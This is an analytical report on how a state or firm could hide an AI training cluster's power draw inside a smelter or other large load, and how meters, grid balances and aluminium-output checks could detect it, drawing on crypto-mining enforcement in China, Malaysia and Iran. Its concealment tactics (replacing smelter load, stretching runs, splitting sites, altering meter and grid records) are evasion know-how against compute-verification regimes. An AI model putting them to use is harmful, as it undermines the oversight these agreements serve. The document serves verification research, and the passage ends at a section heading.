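# Hiding an AI Training Cluster's Power Use Among Industrial and Shared Loads, and How It Can Be Detected

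## What would be hidden, and how many megawatts it needs

To train a large AI model, developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process a body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The size of a training run is usually measured in arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so researchers who fear what such models could do have drafted international agreements, none of them in force, that would cap the number of operations.

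Policing a cap on AI training mostly means keeping track of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets out a detailed draft agreement that would move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored buildings. A party that wanted to cheat would therefore keep a training cluster (a set of AI chips networked to train one model together) at an undeclared site. Because the cluster would need a lot of electricity day and night, the party might hide it at a place that already draws a lot, such as a smelter, a steelworks, a military base or an ordinary data-centre campus. Whether the extra load would stand out there depends first on its size.

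### Why a cap needs a search

Inspectors can monitor only the chips that owners declare or that a search finds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. The paper could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It also cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI had located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The group was looking only for large, visible sites, and most of the remaining chips are presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped.

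*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over trying to detect secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, a covert building may be hard to spot, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over many buildings. The preference seems right for chips not yet made, but tracking helps much less with the millions that buyers already own when an agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that even perfect tracking of new chips leaves one search to do, at entry into the agreement.

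Electricity use is worth searching for because every chip needs power and an outsider can sometimes measure it without asking. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring, along with satellite imagery and whistleblowers, among the methods a state can use without the suspect's approval. The state might obtain grid data through espionage or place its own devices to measure activity on the grid. Economists have similarly used published data to compare China's reported growth with its energy use and argue that the growth figures were too high. It may also be possible to learn what the power is used for. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a test that identifies training from a facility's power draw without trusting the operator. However, Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could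 try to evade monitoring by masking the load or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

### Power, energy and the route to the building

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, and a megawatt (MW) is a million. A kettle draws 2 to 3 kW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh), and a cluster that draws 50 MW for 90 days (2,160 hours) uses 108,000 MWh. The distinction matters because some records give power at a moment and others, such as monthly bills, give mainly energy.

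Engineers use "load" both for equipment that draws power and for the amount it draws. A computing site's load is high and nearly flat around the clock, unlike an office building's, which climbs in the morning and falls at night. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this flatness as a computing site's main signature in utility records. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A utility will notice a customer with a flat 10 MW load, but it cannot tell from the size of the load what the customer does.

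The operator could make the load less flat, but it would be expensive. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, roughly estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024 that chips and servers make up 80% of the cost of owning and running a cluster, the data centre 10%, and electricity the other 10%. Switching everything off for eight hours a night to look like a factory on two shifts would waste a third of the capacity of equipment that costs far more than the power.

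A training cluster's power draw is flat only at the scale of hours. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. When a job stops, its chips stop calculating and draw less power until it restarts.

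Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove that heat also use electricity. The industry expresses this cooling overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Patel says the largest cloud companies achieve about 1.1 or lower, and he expected 1.5 or 1.6 at a converted cryptocurrency mine in Texas, where 300 MW of generation would deliver only 180 to 200 MW to the chips.

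Electricity passes several points on its way to the site where someone could measure it. A generator produces it, and a transformer raises the voltage so that long transmission lines lose less of it as heat. Transformers at a substation near the customer then lower the voltage. A large industrial customer often has its own substation. The revenue meter, which the utility uses for billing, is near the property boundary and usually records average use over intervals of several minutes. Past the meter, the site's own cables and transformers distribute the power to its buildings. In a data centre, the power then goes through backup batteries and distribution cabinets to the server racks.

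A cluster inside a smelter's fence would normally be on the customer's side of that meter. The meter would record only the sum of the host load (what the smelter would draw anyway) and the incremental load (what the cluster adds), so the bill would not separate the two. Electricity from private generation, which the site produces on or beside its own land, never passes through the utility's meter.

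### From training operations to megawatts

Two short formulas turn a limit on training into an electrical load.

*Chips = training operations ÷ (seconds × peak speed of one chip × fraction of peak achieved)*

*Megawatts = chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000*

This estimate assumes a training run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the figure given in the definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft. Chips run below their peak in real training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so the estimate also assumes that they average 35% of peak. One H100 then performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 operations in the 90 days, or about 2.7 × 10^21. A run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 37,000 H100s. At 1.35 kW each, including a share of the power for servers, networking and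 cooling, they draw about 50 MW.

Every other row in the table follows by multiplying or dividing by ten.

| Training operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Load | Energy over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 370 | 0.5 MW | 1,100 MWh |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 5 MW | 11,000 MWh |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 50 MW | 108,000 MWh |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 500 MW | 1,080,000 MWh |

By the same arithmetic, Meta's 16,384 chips would have drawn about 22 MW and performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 54 days.

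Someone hiding a training run can lower its power draw by spreading it over more time. Over a year, 10^26 operations need about 9,200 chips and 12 MW; over 30 days, they need 111,000 chips and 150 MW. Both runs use the same 108,000 MWh. The slower run is therefore harder to notice in a reading of power at any one moment, but the operator still has to explain just as much electricity in the accounts.

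The assumption that the chips run at 35% of peak is the least certain input. In estimating what training runs cost, Scher and colleagues assumed 50% of peak and 8-bit numbers. At 50%, the 10^26 run needs 26,000 chips and 35 MW. The H100 also handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if the developer can use them throughout training, the run needs only 13,000 chips and about 18 MW. Figures like these are the right ones for an analyst who wants to know the smallest load that could conceal a given violation. A competent but unexceptional team would draw closer to the 50 MW implied by the 35% assumption.

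Published figures for power per chip also differ, mostly because they include different equipment. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, Teague and colleagues give 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. Patel's rule of thumb is 1,200 to 1,400 watts per H100 "all-in", or 120 to 140 MW for the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which scales to 100 MW. At 100 to 150 MW per 100,000 H100s, the run of 10^26 operations would need 37 to 56 MW. Newer chips would need less power for the same run. Patel put the generation after the H100 at about 2,000 watts per chip all-in for two to three times the speed, which would reduce the 50 MW to between 25 and 37 MW.

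The "all-in" figure of 1.35 kW may not include cooling. If it covers only the computing equipment, a PUE of 1.1 raises the 50 MW to 55 MW, and a PUE of 1.5 raises it to 75 MW. The higher PUE may be more realistic for a hidden site, because an operator who fits a cluster into an old factory hall and cannot install conspicuous cooling equipment will probably cool it inefficiently.

The concealer may also split the cluster across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of around 5,000 chips that together carry out one large training run, since anyone training in secret has strong reason to spread out their chips. Eight such sites could hold the 37,000 chips, and each site would draw less than 7 MW. Training across distant sites loses some efficiency, but outsiders know very little about how much.

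### The limits in draft agreements

How many megawatts count as a violation depends on the agreement, and the drafts are a factor of a thousand apart.

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest ceiling. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. For post-training (further training of an existing model), the ban starts at 10^23. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They set the limits this low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations each year. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) already exceed the ceiling. Training either one over 90 days would need only 2 to 2.5 MW.

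Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in three other proposals, all from 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 operations. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both ban runs above 10^27 operations and require a licence for runs of 10^25 or more. *A Narrow Path* would also cap processing speed at 10^19 operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^20. The loads below are calculated with the same assumptions as before, treating each speed cap as a limit on the peak speed of a single site.

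| Proposal | Training banned above | Load for a 90-day run of that size | Cap on speed | Load at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 0.5 MW | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring | 0.02 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | 5 MW | none | n/a |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations | 500 MW | 10^19 per second | 14 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 500 MW | 10^20 per second | 140 MW |

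Where a draft caps both computing speed and total operations, the speed cap determines how small a site inspectors need to find. Under Miotti's numbers, a site of about 10,000 H100s already exceeds the speed cap, though it draws only 14 MW and would need nine years to reach 10^27 operations. An inspector enforcing that agreement who looked only for 500 MW sites would miss it. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licences at much lower speeds, 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 0.14 and 1.4 MW.

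Electricity use can't reveal the smallest clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a 100 kW load is lost among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Scher and colleagues rely on such small clusters taking too long to reach a limit. This works for their main limit of 10^24 operations, which 16 chips would take close to six years to perform. It works less well for the post-training limit of 10^23, which the same chips would reach in about seven months, and metering a factory's electricity won't close that gap. Searching by electricity use starts to make sense at a few megawatts, which is still small beside a smelter's load.

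### A firm or a state

Suppose first that a company hides a cluster from its own government. The government can order the utility to hand over years of meter readings, read the company's application for a grid connection, and send inspectors to the site. The company controls its own declarations, such as how many tonnes it says it produced, and any meters inside the fence, but not the utility's billing record. The utility has no stake in the deception and a strong interest in getting paid.

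If a government is hiding the cluster from other governments, the utility, the grid operator, the statistics office and quite possibly the smelter all answer to it. It can make the meter readings, production figures and national totals match, so a match proves very little. Foreign analysts have to rely on what they can measure from outside, what their intelligence services can steal, and any instruments the agreement entitles them to install.

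Scher and colleagues' draft separates two problems. Each country first has to find the unregistered clusters within its own borders, including those of small organisations and individuals. Other countries then need reason to believe that it searched properly and is not hiding any clusters itself. Scher and colleagues think this worry is greatest between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main adversary is a well-resourced state, but they note that a government could use many of the same methods to regulate its own companies.

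The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in this literature. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods that don't need the suspect's consent, while Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation. Both are right, but about different data. Utilities keep detailed records of each customer, which are excellent evidence against a firm, but when the suspect is a state, they are available only if the state provides them. The data an outsider can collect alone is less detailed, but it doesn't rely on records written by the suspect.

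Many real cases would fall in between. The state may own a smelter, or a provincial government may protect a large local employer from the national government. In such cases, it matters who could alter the meter data and whether that person answers to someone who wants to keep the cluster secret.

### A factory that already draws the power

The same conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast did much to spread the idea of using heavy industry as cover. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how long China would need to build the world's largest AI data centre. Dylan Patel (no relation) said he did not think anyone abroad would notice. He argued that China builds so many factories and power plants that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) would be a tiny share of the total: "It would be very easy to hide it." He gave the example of the world's largest aluminium mill, which he believed was in China and used more than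 5 gigawatts by itself. He did not know whether outsiders could tell if it switched from aluminium to "making AI", since China could open ten other mills to replace the lost metal. Some online retellings call the mill a steelworks.

The expert was thinking aloud and offered no measurements. Teague and colleagues also take the general idea seriously. After studying data centres on the seabed, they judged them a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground or "industrially disguised" sites on land. But the claim conflates two comparisons. A gigawatt is small compared with China's total electricity use, but not compared with the capacity of the substation that has to carry it, and an inspector who already suspects a particular site will look at the substation.

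The example also assumes far more power than a concealer would need. Five gigawatts would run 3.7 million H100s at 1.35 kW each, so a concealer with the mill's whole supply would run short of chips long before it ran short of power. Dwarkesh Patel drew much the same conclusion on air, that any control over Chinese AI would then have to work through the chips. A secret run of 10^26 operations would take 1% of the mill's supply and a run of 10^25 would take 0.1%, so the mill could keep making aluminium during either.

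The concealer therefore has two options, replacement and addition. With replacement, which Dylan Patel described, the computers take over some or all of the mill's load, so the site's total load stays the same but the mill produces less metal or none. With addition, the mill produces as much metal as before and the total load rises by the cluster's share. Load readings alone can reveal addition but not replacement. Both, however, raise the site's electricity use per tonne of metal. Subtracting the electricity that the declared tonnage should have needed from the electricity the site actually used gives a residual, which includes the cluster's use unless somebody has falsified the tonnage or the meter readings.

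## How much extra load meters and grid statistics can detect

A revenue meter records a hidden 50 MW cluster and the 500 MW smelter around it as a single load, so an analyst has to estimate how much the smelter would have used on its own. This is harder with records that cover more users. Substation figures combine the smelter with its neighbours, and national figures combine thousands of large users, whose normal variation can easily exceed the cluster's load.

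### The rule for a steady load

At an innocent site the residuals (measured use minus expected use) scatter around zero, because equipment breaks down, the weather changes and no estimate is perfect. A cluster that runs day and night raises every residual by the same amount. It becomes detectable when that amount exceeds a chosen multiple of the scatter, plus an allowance for bias:

*Smallest detectable load = k × s ÷ √n + b*

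Here *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, which measures how widely they scatter, and *n* is the number of independent readings the analyst averages. The bias, *b*, is the largest error that could push all the readings in the same direction.

The analyst chooses *k*. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a *k* of 3 flags an innocent site about once in 740 tests, so a utility that tested 1,000 innocent customers every day would raise one or two false alarms a day. Real sites have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher. The test also misses a cluster about half the time if its load is exactly at the limit of 3 times the scatter. For the test to catch a cluster nine times in ten, the load has to be about 4.3 times the scatter.

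Suppose the 500 MW smelter's daily residuals have a standard deviation of 5 MW, or 1% of its load. If there is no bias, one day's reading can reveal a cluster of 15 MW or more. Averaging over 90 days lowers this limit to 1.6 MW, because random errors partly cancel, and averaging over a year lowers it to 0.8 MW. If the estimate of the smelter's expected use could also be biased by 1%, averaging does not remove that error, so the analyst can't tell 5 MW of computing from a 5 MW mistake, however long the records run. The limit is then 20 MW for one day, 6.6 MW for 90 days and 5.8 MW for a year.

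Even this overstates the gain from averaging, because successive days resemble each other. A smelter with a fault on Monday often still has it on Tuesday. If 90 days carry only as much information as ten independent ones, then with the same bias the detection limit is nearly 10 MW.

Comparing a site with its own past removes any bias that stays constant. A meter that has always read 0.2% low will still show a new 50 MW load almost exactly. The comparison works only if the records begin before the cluster does. An operator who added a megawatt a week would reach 50 MW within a year, and software that updates its baseline from the last few weeks might never raise an alarm. Comparison with a fixed earlier year would show the rise.

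### From one meter to a whole country

A class 0.2 electricity meter, a common grade for very large customers, may misread by up to 0.2% in normal use, which is 1 MW at the 500 MW smelter. The meter can't take the supply's full voltage and current, so instrument transformers scale both down first, and the voltage and current scaling can each add a similar error. If all three errors were 0.2% in the same direction, the reading would be off by 3 MW. Meter error alone therefore can't hide a 50 MW cluster, and the smelter's own variation in power use matters more.

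At a substation, or on a feeder (a line that supplies a group of customers), the utility can compare the electricity that went in with the total on the customers' meters. The difference includes line loss (the heat given off by cables and transformers) and unmetered use such as some street lighting, and may include theft. Engineers can calculate line loss, which grows with the square of the current, only approximately. For example, a substation that supplies 200 MW might be expected to lose 3% of it, or 6 MW. If that calculation could be off by a fifth, the uncertainty is 1.2 MW, and a 0.5% error in the substation's own meter contributes 1 MW. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 1.6 MW. Setting the detection limit at three times that gives roughly 5 MW. On a 10 MW feeder, the same percentages give a limit of about 0.2 MW. Waiting longer improves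 these limits very little, because an error in the line-loss estimate is a bias and doesn't average out.

But an energy balance of this kind finds only electricity that no customer's meter recorded. If an operator taps the line ahead of the meter or has the meter altered, the utility sees a gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity metered. An operator hiding 50 MW can avoid this gap by putting the cluster behind the smelter's meter and having the smelter pay the bill, because both totals then include the cluster's consumption.

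A province's grid losses are larger than the power use of most clusters. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that about 5% of the electricity sent through American transmission and distribution lines is lost. At that rate, a province with an average load of 30,000 MW would lose 1,500 MW. If analysts could predict the loss to within 10%, or 150 MW, the smallest unmetered load they could detect would be three times that, or 450 MW. A cluster that pays for its power would appear in the province's industrial consumption instead. To detect it, analysts would have to predict how much power all the province's industry should have used, and an uncertainty of just 1% of the province's total load, or 300 MW, would raise the smallest detectable load to 900 MW.

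National statistics are also hard to compare because different agencies count different things. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country used about 9,852 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) in 2024 but generated only about 9,418 TWh. Imports don't explain the gap, because China imports very little electricity. The generation figure covers only producers above a certain size, so it leaves out many small ones, including owners of rooftop solar panels. The gap of 434 TWh is an average of 49,000 MW, or almost a thousand clusters of 50 MW. An analyst could adjust for the missing producers, but even if the adjusted figures were uncertain by only 0.1% of China's average load of 1,120,000 MW, a hidden load would need to reach about 3,400 MW, about three times that uncertainty, to stand out.

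| Record | Average load | Uncertainty assumed | Smallest detectable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter's revenue meter, one day | 500 MW | 5 MW of scatter and 5 MW of bias | 20 MW |
| Smelter's revenue meter, 90 days | 500 MW | the same | 7 to 10 MW |
| Balance of one feeder | 10 MW | 0.08 MW | 0.2 MW, if unmetered |
| Balance of one substation | 200 MW | 1.6 MW | 5 MW, if unmetered |
| Province's losses | 30,000 MW | 150 MW | 450 MW, if unmetered |
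| Province's consumption | 30,000 MW | 300 MW | 900 MW |
| China's national statistics | 1,120,000 MW | 1,120 MW | 3,400 MW |

The uncertainties are illustrative. An inspector should replace them with values from the site's or the grid's own history, though this is unlikely to change the ordering. Dylan Patel's remark that China could easily hide a gigawatt is true for national statistics and perhaps for a large province's consumption. It is badly wrong for the smelter's own meter, unless the computers replace part of the smelter's load instead of adding to it.

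### Knowing what the load is

Finding an unexplained 10 MW load does not reveal what the power is used for. The Americans for Responsible Innovation policy brief *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* points out that even at declared data centres, grid operators see the total load but not how much of it goes to computing and how much to cooling.

Many innocent sites have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW (70% confidence interval). The true count is probably higher because the estimate misses many Chinese facilities and data centres that companies run for themselves. Large hospitals and university campuses also draw steady power at this scale, as do the smelters and paper mills already mentioned. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines average 75 MW each, more than the cluster that could perform 10^26 operations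 in 90 days would draw, and some mines reach 500 MW.

Lower thresholds produce far more candidates. At 1 MW, the load of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster's power use looks much like that of a cold-storage warehouse, a hotel or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. Koopmanschap and Barten could only estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres exceed that size.

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the operations a data centre has performed from the energy it receives, reversing the previous section's conversion of operations into megawatts. This works for a building known to contain AI chips. Applied to a smelter's unexplained 10 MW, it gives the most training that the load could support. That helps in deciding whether to look further, but it does not show that any training took place.

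### Concealed cryptocurrency mining

Nobody has published a case of a hidden AI cluster being found through its electricity use, but governments have spent years looking for a very similar load, Bitcoin mining. Miners compete for new coins using specialised computers that draw power day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat. Unlike training chips, these computers don't need fast connections to one another, so a miner can spread them over hundreds of houses.

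The industry measures mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimated that mining machines used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses by June 2024. At that efficiency, 1 EH/s needs 28.2 MW.

**China.** The government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked the aftermath using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. China's reported share of world mining fell to effectively zero in July and August, jumped to 22.29% in September and was still 21.11% in January 2022. The January share was about 40 EH/s, which would take 1,100 MW at 2024 efficiency. The older machines in use at the time must have drawn more.

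The Cambridge researchers did not believe miners could have built secret sites on this scale in a month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped mining, and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location until they felt safer. This practice makes all such figures uncertain. For example, the pools' data put 3.06% of world mining in Germany, where the researchers knew of no meaningful mining.

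Five years after it banned Bitcoin mining, China was still the world's third-largest miner. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), an estimate from the mining-services company Luxor, put its share of world mining at 12.2%, or 115 EH/s, compared with 14.1% in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Cambridge estimated that Bitcoin mining used 138 TWh a year. A newer Cambridge study found 38% more, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, which would be about 190 TWh, or 21,700 MW on average. China's share of that is about 2,600 MW.

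That is only 0.2% of China's average load and below the 3,400 MW detection limit for national statistics. Data from the mining pools revealed it, not the electricity accounts. A training cluster has no pool to report to, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that its operator can keep its outside traffic small or cut it off. But the Cambridge researchers say that the underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid power, so their survival is weak evidence about whether a single 50 MW site could stay hidden. Neither they nor Philpot reports whether utility staff helped.

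The Malaysian cases are mostly theft. According to the ministry's figures in Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025), investigators found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of RM4.57 billion (ringgit) to the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB). A deputy minister put the annual loss at RM700 million, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). Assuming a kilowatt-hour costs 0.40 to 0.50 ringgit, that annual loss is equivalent to a continuous load of 160 to 200 MW.

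Two other counts suggest a load of about this size. Philpot puts Malaysia at 6 EH/s, or about 170 MW at 2024 efficiency, though this includes any legal mines. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police took 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. At 3.3 kW each, the machines would have drawn 250 MW running all at once. The average raid yielded only 25 machines, or about 80 kW.

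TNB finds such sites partly by energy balance. It has installed meters at distribution transformers, the last transformers before the customer, to compare what each one supplies with what the neighbourhood's meters record. An unrecorded load of a few tens of kilowatts is noticeable at this level. In Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof credited the transformer meters and household smart meters with raising the number of thefts detected from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. Investigators also use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for unusually hot buildings.

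The minister may be overstating the meters' role in finding mines. The 5,133 cases in his figures involved losses of RM41 million, about 1% of what the ministry says miners stole over roughly the same period. Other methods probably found most of the large mines. Complaints from neighbours may have led to some of them. In a 2022 case that may not have involved mining, the Energy Commission (2022) found illegal connections at five vacant premises around the town of Kajang after residents reported frequent disruptions to their supply.

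Miners tried to bribe the utility's employees. The head of Malaysia's anti-corruption commission, quoted in The Star's *TNB fights electricity theft with key input from MACC* (2024), said that one suspect had offered TNB employees RM3,000 to RM300,000 to take no action and leak information. TNB's chief executive said in a statement reported by Malay Mail (2022) that no employee had accepted, and that staff had reported the offers and then worked undercover with the commission for more than two years against a syndicate with 998 premises. TNB has an obvious interest in that account. Prosecutors have also charged two men with offering RM56,000 in bribes in 2020 and 2021 for information about TNB's raids, according to a press clipping on TNB's website. Both pleaded not guilty.

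Iran is closer to the case of a cluster inside a factory. The head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company said in ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* that most illegal miners disguise their sites as industrial facilities because industry gets cheaper power. He put unlicensed mining at more than 1,400 MW. In Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025), the state electricity company Tavanir said it had confiscated 240,000 machines in three years and that they had used 800 MW. Both figures come to about 3.3 kW per machine, so officials may well have calculated the load from the number of machines instead of metering it.

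Tavanir's largest figure seems to rest on an observed drop in load. National consumption fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline, Iran International reported. The drop would measure the hidden load directly if nothing else had stopped, but a war and an internet outage also close offices, shops and factories, which lowers consumption too.

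The mining data point to a much smaller load. Philpot's figures give Iran about 7 EH/s in mid-2025, which would need only 200 MW at 2024 efficiency. Old machines might use two or three times as much, but not twelve times. Either Iranian miners hid their location very well, which sanctions give them every reason to do, or Tavanir blamed them for more of the power shortage than they caused, or both. The same exercise would face a different obstacle with AI, because a training cluster can keep working through an internet outage.

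At least some sites were found in simpler ways. According to Iran International, an Iranian official said that one mine had caused voltage drops across its area and that residents had complained. Combs (2026) reported in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that the authorities were also offering rewards for tips. None of these accounts mentions utility staff helping to hide a mine.

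**Kazakhstan.** Many miners moved to Kazakhstan after the Chinese ban. By the Cambridge figures, mining there peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, or at least 770 MW. Much of it was done openly. The total load became apparent through repeated power cuts late that year, after which the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. The Cambridge researchers do not say how much of the mining was unregistered, how officials found the unregistered miners, or whether anyone at a utility protected them.

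A training cluster at a smelter would avoid most of what exposed these miners. Its operator would pay for the electricity, so the readings from TNB's transformer meters would match the amount billed. A substation built for hundreds of megawatts could probably carry the load without dimming anyone's lights. A tip could still expose the cluster, because any of the workers needed to install and repair its tens of thousands of chips could report it.

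### When the state runs the meters

In Malaysia the utility was the victim, so its employees had someone to report a bribe to. If a government hides the cluster, the utility itself would order employees to keep quiet, and they would have to report it abroad at considerable risk.

The government would also need to falsify very little. If it deleted a 50 MW cluster from the smelter's meter readings, the missing electricity would appear as a gap in the substation's balance, where the detection limit was about 5 MW, so officials would have to alter that record too. In the accounts of a 30,000 MW province, they could then hide the 50 MW by reporting losses of 5.17% instead of 5%, which a foreign analyst would have no reason to question. Officials could also leave the electricity records alone, report the 50 MW as ordinary industrial use, and count on nobody abroad seeing the smelter's own bill.

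Venezuela is a mild example of a state that bans cryptocurrency mining while reportedly doing it. The government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate for the country rose that quarter from 5 to 6 EH/s, or about 170 MW. According to a specialist on Venezuela he cites, the state runs the overwhelming majority of the machines, using power that the grid cannot carry away from the generating plants, while the authorities pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid. Philpot could see this only because the state's machines compete in a public network.

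For a foreign inspector, the limits in the table apply only to readings that the host government could not have altered. The government could have altered national and provincial statistics, which are also too coarse. If the agreement lets inspectors install and seal their own meters on every line into the smelter, and they have a figure for the smelter's output that they trust, the 7 to 10 MW limit applies again to power from the grid.

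## Checking a smelter's or steelworks' electricity against its output

A sealed meter measures how much electricity entered a smelter. To calculate the residual, an inspector also needs to know how much the smelting should have used. For aluminium, chemistry fixes this amount within fairly narrow limits. Steelmaking's electricity use is less predictable, but a steelworks has other weaknesses as a hiding place.

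### How much electricity a tonne of aluminium needs

Refineries turn bauxite ore into alumina (aluminium oxide). A smelter dissolves the alumina in cells, or pots, filled with molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, at about 950 °C. Direct current flows through this bath from carbon blocks, called anodes, to a carbon lining below. Molten aluminium collects at the bottom of the cell, while the oxygen combines with the anodes and leaves as carbon dioxide, so the anodes slowly burn away. A smelter connects hundreds of cells in series to form a potline, so the same current passes through every one.

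By Faraday's law, the mass of metal is proportional to the electric charge that passes through the cell. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons. DoITPoMS's *Aluminium production*, a page of teaching material, calculates from this that a kilogram needs 10.73 million coulombs, where a coulomb is the charge that one ampere carries in a second. Energy is charge multiplied by voltage, so each volt across the cell costs 2.98 kWh per kilogram, or 2.98 MWh per tonne:

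*MWh per tonne = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency*

Current efficiency is the share of the current that ends up producing metal, usually 85% to 95% according to DoITPoMS.

*Carbon Anode in Carbon History* breaks down a typical cell voltage of 4.45 V. The chemical reaction itself needs about 1.2 V, and another 0.6 V makes it run at a useful speed. The remaining 2.6 V or so overcomes the resistance of the bath and the carbon. At 90% current efficiency, 4.45 V means 14.7 MWh per tonne. A better cell, at 4.2 V and 94%, needs 13.3 MWh. DoITPoMS assumes 5 V, which is too high for a modern plant and gives 16.6 MWh at 90%.

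About half the energy supplied to a smelting cell leaves it as heat, according to *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*. Much of this heat is needed to keep the bath molten, so a smelter can't cut its power use by much at short notice or switch off overnight.

Published averages for a smelter's electricity use per tonne are either DC or AC figures. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* defines the DC figure as the power used by the cells alone. The AC figure adds the power used by auxiliaries, such as pollution control, and by the rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current. *1.5 °C pathways for the Global Industry Classification (GICS) sectors* gives world averages of 13.4 MWh per tonne (DC) and 14.2 MWh per tonne (AC).

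Chinese smelters use less electricity per tonne of aluminium than the world average. SMM's *The International Aluminium Association issues a report on the life cycle inventory* gave 2019 AC averages of 13.531 MWh per tonne for China and 14.273 MWh for the world, including China, a gap of about 5%. The International Aluminium Institute's *Development Of The Aluminum Industry And Technology In China* (2024) puts China's AC average at 13.448 MWh per tonne in 2022, down from 17.56 MWh in 1983. The commodity-data firm SunSirs reports that China's AC figure fell a further 0.36% in the year to the first half of 2025.

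New plants use a similar amount of electricity per tonne. Argus' *Viewpoint* describes one under construction in Inner Mongolia that will use 4.65 billion kWh to make 350,000 tonnes a year, or 13.3 MWh per tonne.

An inspector should not compare a revenue meter's reading directly with these averages, because the AC figure leaves out the casting shop and the plant that bakes the anodes, and many smelters run both behind the same meter. The statistics also depend on companies' voluntary reports, and the figures for China and the world include estimates to fill gaps.

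### A smelter with 50 or 150 MW to explain

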